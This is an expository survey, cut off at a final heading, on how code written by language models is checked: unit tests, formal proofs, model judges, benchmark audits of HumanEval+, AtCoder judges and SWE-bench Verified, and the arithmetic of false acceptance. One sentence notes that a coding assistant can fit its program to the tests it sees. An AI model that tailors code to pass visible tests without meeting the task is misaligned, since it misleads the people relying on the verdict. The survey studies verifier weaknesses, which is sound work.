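# Checking code written by language models: tests, proofs and model judges

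## What a verifier is and what its verdict means

When a large language model writes a program from a description in ordinary English, someone or something has to check that the program does what the description asked for. There are three common ways to do this. A developer can run the program on sample inputs and look at the outputs. A developer can also ask for a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly on every possible input, and have a machine check the proof. Or a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the program, can read the code and give an opinion.

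A verifier is any procedure that takes a program and accepts or rejects it, so tests, proofs and model judges all count. They differ greatly in how much confidence an acceptance justifies and in how much work people have to do before the procedure can run.

### The largest element of a list

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, including in cases that an informal description leaves open. For example, "return the largest number in a list of whole numbers" doesn't cover what should happen when the list is empty. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output.

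Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, use this very function to show what a specification looks like in Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs in the language Rust. Their precondition is that the list has at least one element. For a list *a* and a result *m*, their postcondition is:

- for every position *i* in the list, *a*[*i*] ≤ *m*;
- for at least one position *i* in the list, *a*[*i*] = *m*.

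The specification needs both requirements, that *m* occurs in the list and that no element exceeds *m*. Without the first, a function could ignore its input and always return the largest integer the machine can store. Without the second, it could return the first element. The specification requires nothing for an empty list, so a function that crashes on one still satisfies it.

Testing doesn't require a postcondition. A test runs the program on one input, and a test oracle determines whether the output is right. The oracle may be a stored answer (for the list 3, 1, 2 the answer is 3), a reference solution that someone already trusts, or the postcondition itself, evaluated on the output. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) uses Eiffel, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions into the code. The same lines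 then serve as the oracle in a test and as the statement to be proved in a proof.

An oracle can easily check less than its author intended. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* gives a property-based test for a sorting function. In this kind of test, the author states a general rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. The rule here is that no element of the output is larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order.

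### Sound, complete, and relative to what

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a program that satisfies it. Wilf and colleagues define these properties using sets. If *Y* is the set of programs that satisfy the specification and *Z* is the set of programs that the verifier accepts, soundness means that *Z* is a subset of *Y*, and completeness means that *Y* is a subset of *Z*. A program in *Z* but not in *Y* is a false acceptance, and a program in *Y* but not in *Z* is a false rejection.

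Either property is easy to get without the other, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Language models do sometimes write verifiers that reject everything. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote verifiers for 222 tasks of the sort that AI agents do, including some code changes. Depending on the model, these verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues examined more closely, about nine in ten false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

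The word "sound" has two opposite uses in the literature. A 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, pointed out that people who analyse running programs typically call a tool sound when it warns only of real bugs, while people who analyse program text call a tool sound when it misses no bugs. The definition above follows the second use.

Soundness is relative to a stated specification, because the specification determines the set *Y*. If a specification for finding the largest element of a list omits the requirement that the result occur in the list, a sound proof checker will correctly accept a function that always returns the largest storable integer, because that function satisfies the specification as written. *VerusEval* (2026) describes the extreme cases, in which every program verifies because no input can satisfy the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition.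 For example, mistakenly writing "length less than zero" instead of "length greater than zero" in a precondition would make it impossible to satisfy.

So "proved correct" is short for "proved to satisfy this specification", and even that depends on assumptions. A proof about a program's text may not hold for the running program if the compiler mistranslates the text or the hardware malfunctions, as Huang and colleagues note. Everything a proof assumes in this way is called its trusted base.

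### Why a finite set of tests is not sound

Huang and colleagues give a faulty version of a function that returns the largest element of a list. It starts with the first element as its result, then goes through the list from position 2, replacing the result whenever it finds a larger element. The loop stops when it reaches the last position instead of after passing it, so the function never checks the last element. It correctly returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it returns 0 for the list 0, 1. It fails exactly when the last element is larger than all the others, so it will pass any test suite that has no such list.

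Better tests would catch this bug, but any finite test suite that leaves out an input will accept a program that is wrong only on that input. Wilf and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a prime-number checker is tested only on the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes. Testing every possible input would rule out such errors, but a single 64-bit integer has 2^64 possible values, and a list can hold many such integers.

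How likely is a wrong program to slip through, then? Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, do the sum for random tests. Suppose that a bug affects a share *e* of all inputs and that a tool draws *k* test inputs independently at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − *e*, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − *e*)^*k*.

If a buggy program fails on a fraction *e* = 0.0001 of inputs, the probability that it passes *k* = 1,000 random tests is about 0.905. A 95% chance of catching the bug would require about 30,000 tests.

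The list function shows how *e* might be so small. A common mistake is to start the provisional result at 0 instead of at the first element. The function then fails only when every number in the list is negative. If the tool generates lists of thirteen numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, the function fails on one list in 8,192 on average, and it passes a thousand random tests with probability 0.89. If the tool generates lists of three numbers, the function fails on one in eight, and the first fifty tests will almost certainly reveal the bug. So *e* depends on how someone chose to generate the inputs as well as on the program.

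Most tests are not random draws, so the formula does not apply to them. A tester who thinks of negative numbers writes the list −3, −1, −2 and finds the mistake at the first attempt, however small *e* is. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this and present their formula only as an illustration. Chosen tests are good at finding the bugs that somebody thought of, but they can be worse than random tests at finding others. The paper cites the binary search in Java's standard library, which computed the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends together. The sum overflowed for very large arrays, but nobody tested with arrays that large, and the bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade. For those tests *e* was in effect zero, so running more of them would not have helped. The formula also does not apply to an attacker who searches for a failing input, because those inputs are not drawn at random.

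A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single failure proves the program wrong if the oracle is right. Huang and colleagues make this point and add that proofs work the other way round, since a successful proof covers every input but a failed attempt often leaves the programmer with no idea what went wrong. When they ran their proof tool, AutoProof, on the faulty function, it reported only that the postcondition "may be violated". That could have meant a wrong program, a wrong specification, a missing hint, or a problem the tool couldn't handle. They had to build another tool to extract a concrete failing list from the prover's internal files. The prover's own example had 11,800 elements, which the new tool reduced to the two-element list 0, 1.

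### Rice's theorem and the supplied proof

No verifier can be both sound and complete for programs in general. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers questions about what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text looks. If the answer to such a question is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

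No algorithm can be a perfect verifier even for the list function, if "correct" includes that the function eventually finishes. Suppose such a verifier existed. Take any program *P* and write a function that runs *P*, discards its output, and then finds the largest element by a method that works. This function is correct exactly when *P* eventually stops, so the verifier could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

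In proof checking, whoever submits the program, a person or a model, also submits an argument that it is correct. The proof checker confirms that each step of the argument follows, so it never has to work out from scratch whether an arbitrary program is correct.

The argument for the list function is short. Wilf and colleagues add two statements to the loop, called invariants because they hold before and after every round. The first is that no element seen so far exceeds the provisional result, and the second is that the provisional result is one of those elements. When the loop ends, "seen so far" means the whole list, so the two invariants together state the postcondition. Verus uses an automatic logic solver for the small steps in between.

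If someone deletes the two invariants, the function still computes what it did before, but Verus can no longer establish the postcondition and rejects it. A sound proof checker rejects correct programs that come without a good enough proof, so a rejection means only that nobody has shown the program to be right. Amrollahi and colleagues, whose experiment left many test-passing programs with neither a proof nor a refutation, describe the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". They also list undecidability as a limit on tests in particular. That seems a little unfair, since Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, and proof checkers work despite it only because they are allowed to reject correct programs.

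### What an acceptance is worth when the verifier makes mistakes

Test suites and model judges are not sound, so in practice it matters how often they are wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers in model training, defines two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the fraction of all wrong programs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the fraction of all correct programs that it rejects. Neither rate is the fraction of *accepted* programs that are correct, which is what a user wants to know.

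Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate programs, 30% of them are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 285 of the 300 correct programs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 80% of the 355 accepted programs are correct.

If the same verifier checks 1,000 candidates for a harder task, on which only 2% are correct, it accepts 19 of the 20 correct programs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 117 accepted programs, about 16%, are correct. The verifier's error rates are the same as before, but there are now so many wrong programs that the tenth it accepts outnumber the correct ones.

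A natural response is to keep asking the model for new programs until the verifier accepts one. This makes it more likely that the user gets *something*, but it does not make the accepted program any more likely to be correct, because each new attempt comes from the same mixture as the last. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let *a* be the probability that a single attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. If the user picks at random among the accepted programs from *N* independent attempts, the probability of ending up with a correct program is

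(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The right-hand factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it climbs towards 1. The ceiling *a*/*s* does not move. For the two cases above:

| Attempts | 30% of candidates correct | 2% of candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 16.2% |
| no limit | 80.3% | 16.2% |

Reducing false acceptances raises the share of accepted programs that are correct much more than reducing false rejections does. In the 2% case, accepting every correct program would raise that share only from 16% to 17%. Reaching 95% would require cutting the false-acceptance rate from one in ten to about one in a thousand. A sound verifier has a false-acceptance rate of zero, so every program it accepts is correct, however rare correct programs are. False rejections then only add time. In the 2% case, a sound verifier that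 rejected half of all correct programs would still accept one after about a hundred attempts on average. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) draw the same contrast between proof checkers and unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, but note that a checker might reject every correct solution to some task, in which case more attempts would not help.

Accepted programs that are wrong can also do harm. In the 30% case, using whatever the verifier accepts is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about four times the benefit of a correct one. In the 2% case, the harm must be less than a fifth of the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues weighed harm against benefit in this way for real model outputs and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts were free. In their data, the tasks that need many attempts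 tend to be the hard ones, where accepted programs are more likely to be wrong.

The example treats the verifier's error rates as fixed, but they also depend on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar measured how often the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, accept wrong programs, using a much larger test suite as the truth. The rate ran from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct. Stroebl and colleagues report that a weaker model's accepted programs are nonetheless more often wrong. This is because a strong model writes so few wrong programs that they make up a smaller share of what the tests accept, even though a larger fraction of them pass. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot catch up, however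 many programs are drawn from it.

The rates in the example are not especially pessimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language model that judged answers to competition mathematics problems, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of correct ones. If 30% of the answers were correct, an accepted answer would be right about 52% of the time. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. These figures are for mathematics, and code may well differ, but they show how much two verifiers for the same task can differ in accuracy.

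### What someone has to write for each task

Before a verifier can run, someone has to prepare a task statement, an oracle or a specification, the inputs, the environment the program runs in, and the harness.

The task statement has to contain every requirement the verifier checks. If a test expects the answer 0 for an empty list and the statement never mentions empty lists, the test will reject programs that satisfy the statement. In real projects, finding all the requirements takes some work. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned recorded conversations between developers and coding assistants into test tasks, and found that 87.6% of the tasks depended on requirements the developer added or changed after the opening message.

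Choosing test inputs is a separate task from checking outputs with an oracle. The list function's postcondition can be used to check any output, but someone still has to choose inputs, such as a list with one element, one with repeated elements, or one whose largest element comes last. A proof doesn't require this choice because it covers every input the precondition permits. Existing projects often supply too few tests. In the public part of the collection by Lu and colleagues, 57.9% of the developers' own changes touched no test file, so the tests had to come from elsewhere.

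A program's environment is the operating system, libraries and tools it needs. Developers had some command-line tools on their own machines that no project file listed, so Lu and colleagues had to search the recorded conversations for them.

The harness is the code that connects the program to the test or proof tool and determines which inputs and functions the tool checks. For the list function, it would load the submitted code, call the right function on each list, handle crashes and count the results. A mistake in the harness can invalidate the results. Yin and colleagues audited 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and discarded 35 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

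One simple check catches some of these faults. For *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), another set of command-line tasks, people wrote a reference solution to every task and ran the tests on both the starting code and that solution. Tests of new behaviour had to fail on the starting code and pass on the solution, while tests of existing behaviour had to pass on both. The makers discarded any task that still broke this rule after three rounds of repair. The check shows that a task is solvable and that its tests fail when the work hasn't been done, but not that the tests would accept a different correct solution or reject a subtly wrong one.

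Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that experienced open-source maintainers spent 40 hours on each task in the company's benchmark. Specifications can take even more work. The specification for a program that finds the largest element of a list is shorter than the program. But for a messy real-world application, *The Specification Spectrum* argues, a complete formal specification is often longer than the application and significantly harder to write.

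## Unit tests for short programs: HumanEval and programming contests

Tests need the least preparation when the program is short and does one thing. Someone writes a description, a solution and some inputs, and a harness runs the model's program on those inputs and checks the results. Many published scores for code-writing models come from such tests, and several groups have since checked the tests themselves.

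### How the grading works

OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021. It has 164 Python tasks. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the body. A test harness then calls the finished function on inputs that the model was not given and compares each result with the expected one. Most tasks store the expected results, but in four tasks the tests draw about a hundred random inputs and compare the function's results with those of a reference solution. A program fails if it returns a single wrong result, crashes or times out. A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which its program passes every test.

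Programming contest sites such as AtCoder and Codeforces work in much the same way, except that participants submit whole programs. The site's judge compiles the program, runs it on a series of hidden inputs, and compares what it prints with the stored outputs. The problem statement gives the maximum input size and the time limit. The time limit is part of the specification because contest problems are often easy to solve slowly. A program that exceeds it counts as wrong, even if it would eventually print the right answer.

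HumanEval's descriptions generally don't mention speed, but its tests need a time limit too, because a program might never finish. When Stroebl and colleagues ran an extended version of the tests, they allowed each program one second per test or four times as long as the reference solution took, whichever was longer. One program that was supposed to write out the numbers from 0 to *n* failed only because it was slow for large *n*, and it is debatable whether that makes it wrong.

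Comparing a program's output with a stored answer can reject correct programs when a problem has several right answers. For example, there may be thousands of ways to order a list of courses so that each comes after its prerequisites. For such problems, problem setters write a special checker, a small program that reads the input and the submitted output. In this example, it confirms that every course appears once and after its prerequisites, which amounts to evaluating the postcondition on the output. Special checkers take extra work and can contain bugs, and researchers who study contest tests often leave these problems out.

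### From HumanEval to HumanEval+

One HumanEval task is to return the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that found the common elements, sorted them, and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. A set of small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happens to list them in increasing order, and the HumanEval tests used only numbers like these. The function returns 8, 1, 6 when both lists are 6, 8, 1.

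This example comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), in which Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs and asked for more inputs that would be hard to handle. This produced about 30 inputs per task. The tool then altered them at random to make about a thousand more, for instance by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list, or deleting part of a string. The expected result for each input was the reference solution's output.

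Randomly altering inputs produces many that a function was never meant to handle, such as a negative length. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote preconditions by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks, and the tool discarded inputs that violated them. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6 in the original.

They graded programs from 26 models with both sets of tests. These are some of the scores when each model wrote one program per task:

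| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6% | 11.0% |

The order changed as well as the level. Phind-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on the original tests and ahead of it on the extended ones.

GPT-4's scores correspond to 145 accepted programs under the original tests and 125 under the extended ones. If the extended tests are right, 20 of the 145 accepted programs, or about one in seven, were wrong. GPT-4 wrote 39 wrong programs in total, so the original tests accepted about half of them. By the same calculation, they accepted one of Vicuna-7B's 146 wrong programs.

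The extended tests are of little use if the reference solutions are wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote every reference solution, compared the new ones with the old, and found that 18 of the old ones were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One with faulty logic was meant to check whether a date is valid. It contained a condition of the form "the month is April, June, September or November *and* the day is below 1 *or* the day is above 30". Python groups the "and" first, so the function rejected the 31st of every month, including December 31, 1999. None of the original tests included a valid date on the 31st.

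If the reference solution that supplies the expected results is wrong, the tests reject correct programs and accept programs that share its mistake. Extending the tests can make this worse, because many of the new inputs may trigger an error that none of the old ones did. HumanEval+ and the related benchmark MBPP+, which extends a collection of beginners' Python tasks, have had similar problems. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function in the harness that crashed on very large numbers. They dropped another 29 MBPP+ tasks and 14 HumanEval+ tasks because some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones.

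### Drawing again from the same model

With two test suites of different strength for the same tasks, researchers can measure what happens when someone keeps asking a model for programs until one passes the weaker suite. Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval tests to accept or reject programs, and treated a program as correct if it also passed the stronger HumanEval+ tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models, and 1,000 from the weakest.

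The wrong programs that passed the original tests had ordinary bugs. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers, which the tests didn't catch because they contained only whole numbers. Another sorted a list of number words correctly but dropped any word that occurred twice. On 70 of the 150 tasks analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and these tasks accounted for most of the effect.

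Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which accepted programs are more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model that uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of attempts at them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and 13% of attempts at them are correct. The model's tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

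With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct with probability 0.84. If the tests reject the first attempt, the probability that the task is hard rises from 0.42 to 0.83, and a program accepted on the second attempt is correct with probability only 0.58. For a program accepted on the third attempt, the probability is 0.42. Someone who loses as much from a wrong program as they gain from a correct one does best to stop after two attempts, even if further attempts take no time or money.

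The exact figures depend on the tests and the model, and in the real data the decline was much slower for some models than for others. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They used only short Python tasks, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds for longer programs. The experiment also assumes that the model learns nothing from a failure, whereas a coding assistant can read the error message and fix the program. The assistant can still fit the program to the tests it sees, though.

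### Auditing a new benchmark before using it

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested how much care is enough when writing a new benchmark in *CodeAssay*. They wrote 188 candidate Python tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. A second author then audited the tasks by trying to break each reference solution, looking for requirements that the description didn't state, and writing wrong programs to see whether the tests would accept them.

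The team kept detailed records for the first 138 tasks, and 87 of these had at least one defect. In 59 tasks, the auditor produced an incorrect program that passed the tests. In 28, the tests checked for something that the description didn't mention. Seven reference solutions failed or contradicted their own tests. The team repaired what it could and dropped three tasks that it couldn't fix.

To see what the repairs changed, they graded 1,890 programs written by seven models, using both the old and the new tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9.0%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and the worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

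The 87 programs that failed the old tests may overstate the problem somewhat, because the models wrote all the programs from the repaired descriptions, while the old tests were meant for slightly different ones. This mismatch doesn't explain the 83 programs that passed the old tests.

Siddeeq and colleagues also split each task's tests in two. The model saw one half and could revise its program once if it failed them, and the other half determined the grade. Across the two prompts, GPT-4o-mini's revisions turned four failing programs into passing ones and three passing programs into failing ones on the hidden tests. The best two models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each failed two of the 185 released tasks under the standard prompt. With so few failures, one or two remaining errors in the tests could decide which model ranks first.

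Tests like these cannot check some requirements. Two of the tasks ask for a counter that several threads can safely use at once. In the standard version of Python, no test of outputs can distinguish a counter with the necessary lock from one without it.

### Wrong programs that contest judges accepted

Contest tests should be better than those of a research benchmark, because experts write them and thousands of participants try to pass them. Xie, Xie and colleagues checked this in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), using 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty. They collected 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted and looked for inputs on which those programs fail.

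Five coding agents wrote the inputs. For each problem, an agent received the statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs that might expose a subtle mistake. It did not see the official tests or the programs being audited. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took a median of 13 minutes per problem.

When a program's output differs from the expected one, the program may be wrong, but so may the expected output, or the input may break the rules of the problem. Xie and colleagues therefore put every failure through several checks:

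1. Eight accepted solutions by people ran on the input, and their majority answer became the expected output.
2. The failing program ran again on a fixed machine, to make sure that the failure was repeatable.
3. A sample of 80 accepted submissions to the same problem voted on the disputed output. If most of them sided with the failing program, the researchers withdrew the finding. Slow programs that try every possibility settled the remaining disputes where they could.
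4. A separate program checked that the input obeyed the limits in the problem statement. A model had written this program from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would have to judge.
5. The researchers removed cases in which the two outputs differed only by rounding.

The inputs from Codex led to 729 repeatable failures. The larger vote removed 125 of them and the rounding check another 15, which left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited. Of these, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. As a last check, a model wrote new solutions to the problems without seeing the expected outputs, and the results of these solutions never differed from the expected outputs.

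Some of the bugs are surprisingly simple. A program that looks for the longest repeated piece of a text returns 0 instead of 1 for the text "aa". Another returns 3 instead of 2 for the single number 3.

Together, the five agents found at least 906 wrong programs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers discarded another 1,094 programs for which the agents had found only illegal inputs, and didn't look for legal ones. One of the researchers checked 203 of the 906 by hand and overturned none of the verdicts.

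These findings rest on agreement between programs, which is weaker evidence than proof. Of the 125 findings that the larger vote removed, 123 concerned a single problem on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with the majority. Without that vote, the count for Codex would have been a fifth too high. But voting failed on 15 inputs in a second experiment, on Codeforces problems, where several model-written programs gave the same wrong answer and outvoted three correct solutions written by people.

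People wrote all the AtCoder programs, so the 2.9% figure isn't an estimate of how often a contest judge accepts a wrong program written by a model. The Codeforces experiment comes closer. Xie and colleagues collected 596 model-written programs that passed the sample tests printed with 41 recent problems, and at least 63 of the programs were wrong. But each problem has only a few sample tests, and Codeforces doesn't publish the full test suites it uses to judge programs.

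The official AtCoder tests were still slightly better than the agents' at catching programs already known to be wrong. They caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for an equal number of random inputs. Most of the programs counted as missed by the official tests had run out of time, which the researchers chose not to treat as a bug. The agents' tests are therefore most useful as an addition to the official ones.

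### Coverage and mutation score

All these audits required somebody to find the missing inputs. Programmers have long used two kinds of numbers to estimate in advance how good a test suite is.

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of its conditions' outcomes that the tests produce, so full branch coverage requires each "if" to come out both true and false. Tests can easily reach full coverage without finding a bug. For example, the loop in Huang and colleagues' faulty list function stops one position early. Given the list 1, 3, 2, 0, the function replaces 1 with 3, keeps 3 when it comes to 2, and correctly returns 3. This one test executes every statement and produces both outcomes of the comparison.

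Mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. For a correct function that finds the largest element in a list, one possible mutant is the version that stops early, and only a list whose last element is larger than all the others will kill it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and a score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing.

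Coverage and mutation score can differ a lot. Siddeeq and colleagues' test suites reach 98.5% statement coverage and 97.0% branch coverage, but their mutation score is 82.6%. The hidden half of the tests, which determines the grades, has a mutation score of 74.8%.

Liu and colleagues provide a direct comparison on programs written by models. They wanted a small version of HumanEval+ that would run faster, so they kept the original tests and added only as many new ones as they needed to preserve some property of the full suite. They tried three properties:

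| Tests used | Tests per task | GPT-4 score | ChatGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Enough to cover the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Enough to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong programs by other models | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Tests chosen to preserve branch coverage reproduced only about a fifth of the drop in GPT-4's score. Those chosen to preserve the detection of mutants reproduced a little under half, and those chosen to preserve the rejections of other models' programs reproduced about four fifths. A few well-chosen tests can therefore reproduce most of the drop caused by several hundred, but the best way of choosing them requires a collection of wrong programs and a strong test suite that has already identified them.

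The mutants in this comparison came from a reference solution that people had checked, but someone testing a new program usually has no such reference. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined whether these scores correlate with the suites' effectiveness in both situations. They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, once from the repaired code and once from the buggy code. When the models worked from repaired code, some coverage measures and the mutation score helped to show which models' tests were better at catching bugs. When they worked from buggy code, coverage was unreliable. Mutation score wasn't applicable, because it requires tests that pass on the program being mutated, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that program.

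Earlier studies of tests written mostly by people found that coverage and mutation score predict little once the number of tests is held fixed. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that the number of tests had this effect when models wrote the tests. Their less favourable result is more relevant to checking a model's code, because nobody yet knows whether that code is correct.

### When models write the tests

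Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues studied the case in which a model writes both the program and the tests, in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026). They had five models write 233,300 Python programs, half of them from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions, and found 73,785 faulty ones by comparing their outputs with those of reference solutions. Most of these were easy to catch, so the researchers kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of their tests exposed, and only the hardest to catch for each task and model, which left 6,066.

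They distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also fails, which requires the right expected result. The function that stops early returns 0 for the list 0, 1, so this list triggers the fault. But a model that reads the faulty code and writes a test from it may well give 0 as the expected result. The test then passes, and it will fail if someone later repairs the function.

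This seems to be what usually happened. Hamidi and colleagues selected test suites that matched the statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score of all the model-written tests combined. On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only 1% to 2%. The AtCoder agents had a much easier job in this respect because they started from a human-written solution that a judge had accepted, so they only had to find good inputs.

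Hamidi and colleagues then hid the faulty code from the model. They gave it the task description and an input known to trigger the fault, and asked only for the expected result. In the best of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the share of detected faults rose from 1% to 28.6%. In 18 of the 20, it stayed below 14%. The improvement appeared only for the suites selected by mutation score, which is odd because better expected results should help any suite that contains a triggering input. The paper's explanation, that new expected results leave coverage unchanged, doesn't account for this.

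These percentages apply to faults that the researchers had selected for being hard to find. Before the selection, the median faulty program gave a wrong result on about a third of the test inputs. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to incomplete descriptions. If a description doesn't specify what should happen in a special case, a model given only that description can't determine what the reference solution does.

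## Tests taken from real repositories: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Most programming work is changing large existing programs. To test models on this work, benchmark makers have mostly reused developers' past changes and the tests those developers wrote, so they don't have to write task descriptions, reference solutions and tests themselves. But the developers wrote their tests to check their own code, and several audits have found that these tests reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones.

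### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and their past versions. On GitHub, a website that hosts many repositories, someone who notices a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short text describing the problem. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and often to the project's tests. The maintainers, who run the project, discuss the proposal and merge it into the main version once they are satisfied.

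*SWE-bench* (2023) drew its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to popular Python projects. It first selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. It then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the change, and kept only those with at least one test that failed before and passed after. This left 2,294 tasks from 12 projects.

Each task consists of:

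- the text of the issue;
- the repository as it stood just before the fix;
- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place;
- pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show whether a patch has broken something else.

A coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, gets the issue and the repository but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs both groups of tests, and the agent solves the task only if every test passes. The developers' change is the reference solution.

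As with LongCLI-Bench, whose tests were checked in the same way, the tests may still reject a different correct solution, and here there is good reason to expect that they often will. A developer who writes tests for a pull request already has the new code. The tests can call a new function by the name the developer chose, or compare a message word for word, and this does no harm within the project. But the issue often comes from someone else, who wrote it before any solution existed, so it leaves out the developers' later decisions that affect the tests.

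OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a function accepts a setting named `copy` but ignores it, though the reporter isn't sure that this is a bug. The developers decided to phase the setting out, so their test requires a warning with an exact wording, including the version in which support will end. An agent fails this test if it makes the setting work, or if it guesses the developers' decision but words the warning differently.

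### Screening 1,699 tasks by hand

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a rating of 2 or more on either question.

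The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems excluded 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and called the set SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

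The screening was much better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. The developers could mention lenient tests in a free-text field, but OpenAI didn't ask them to rate how lenient every task's tests were.

### The tasks that models kept failing

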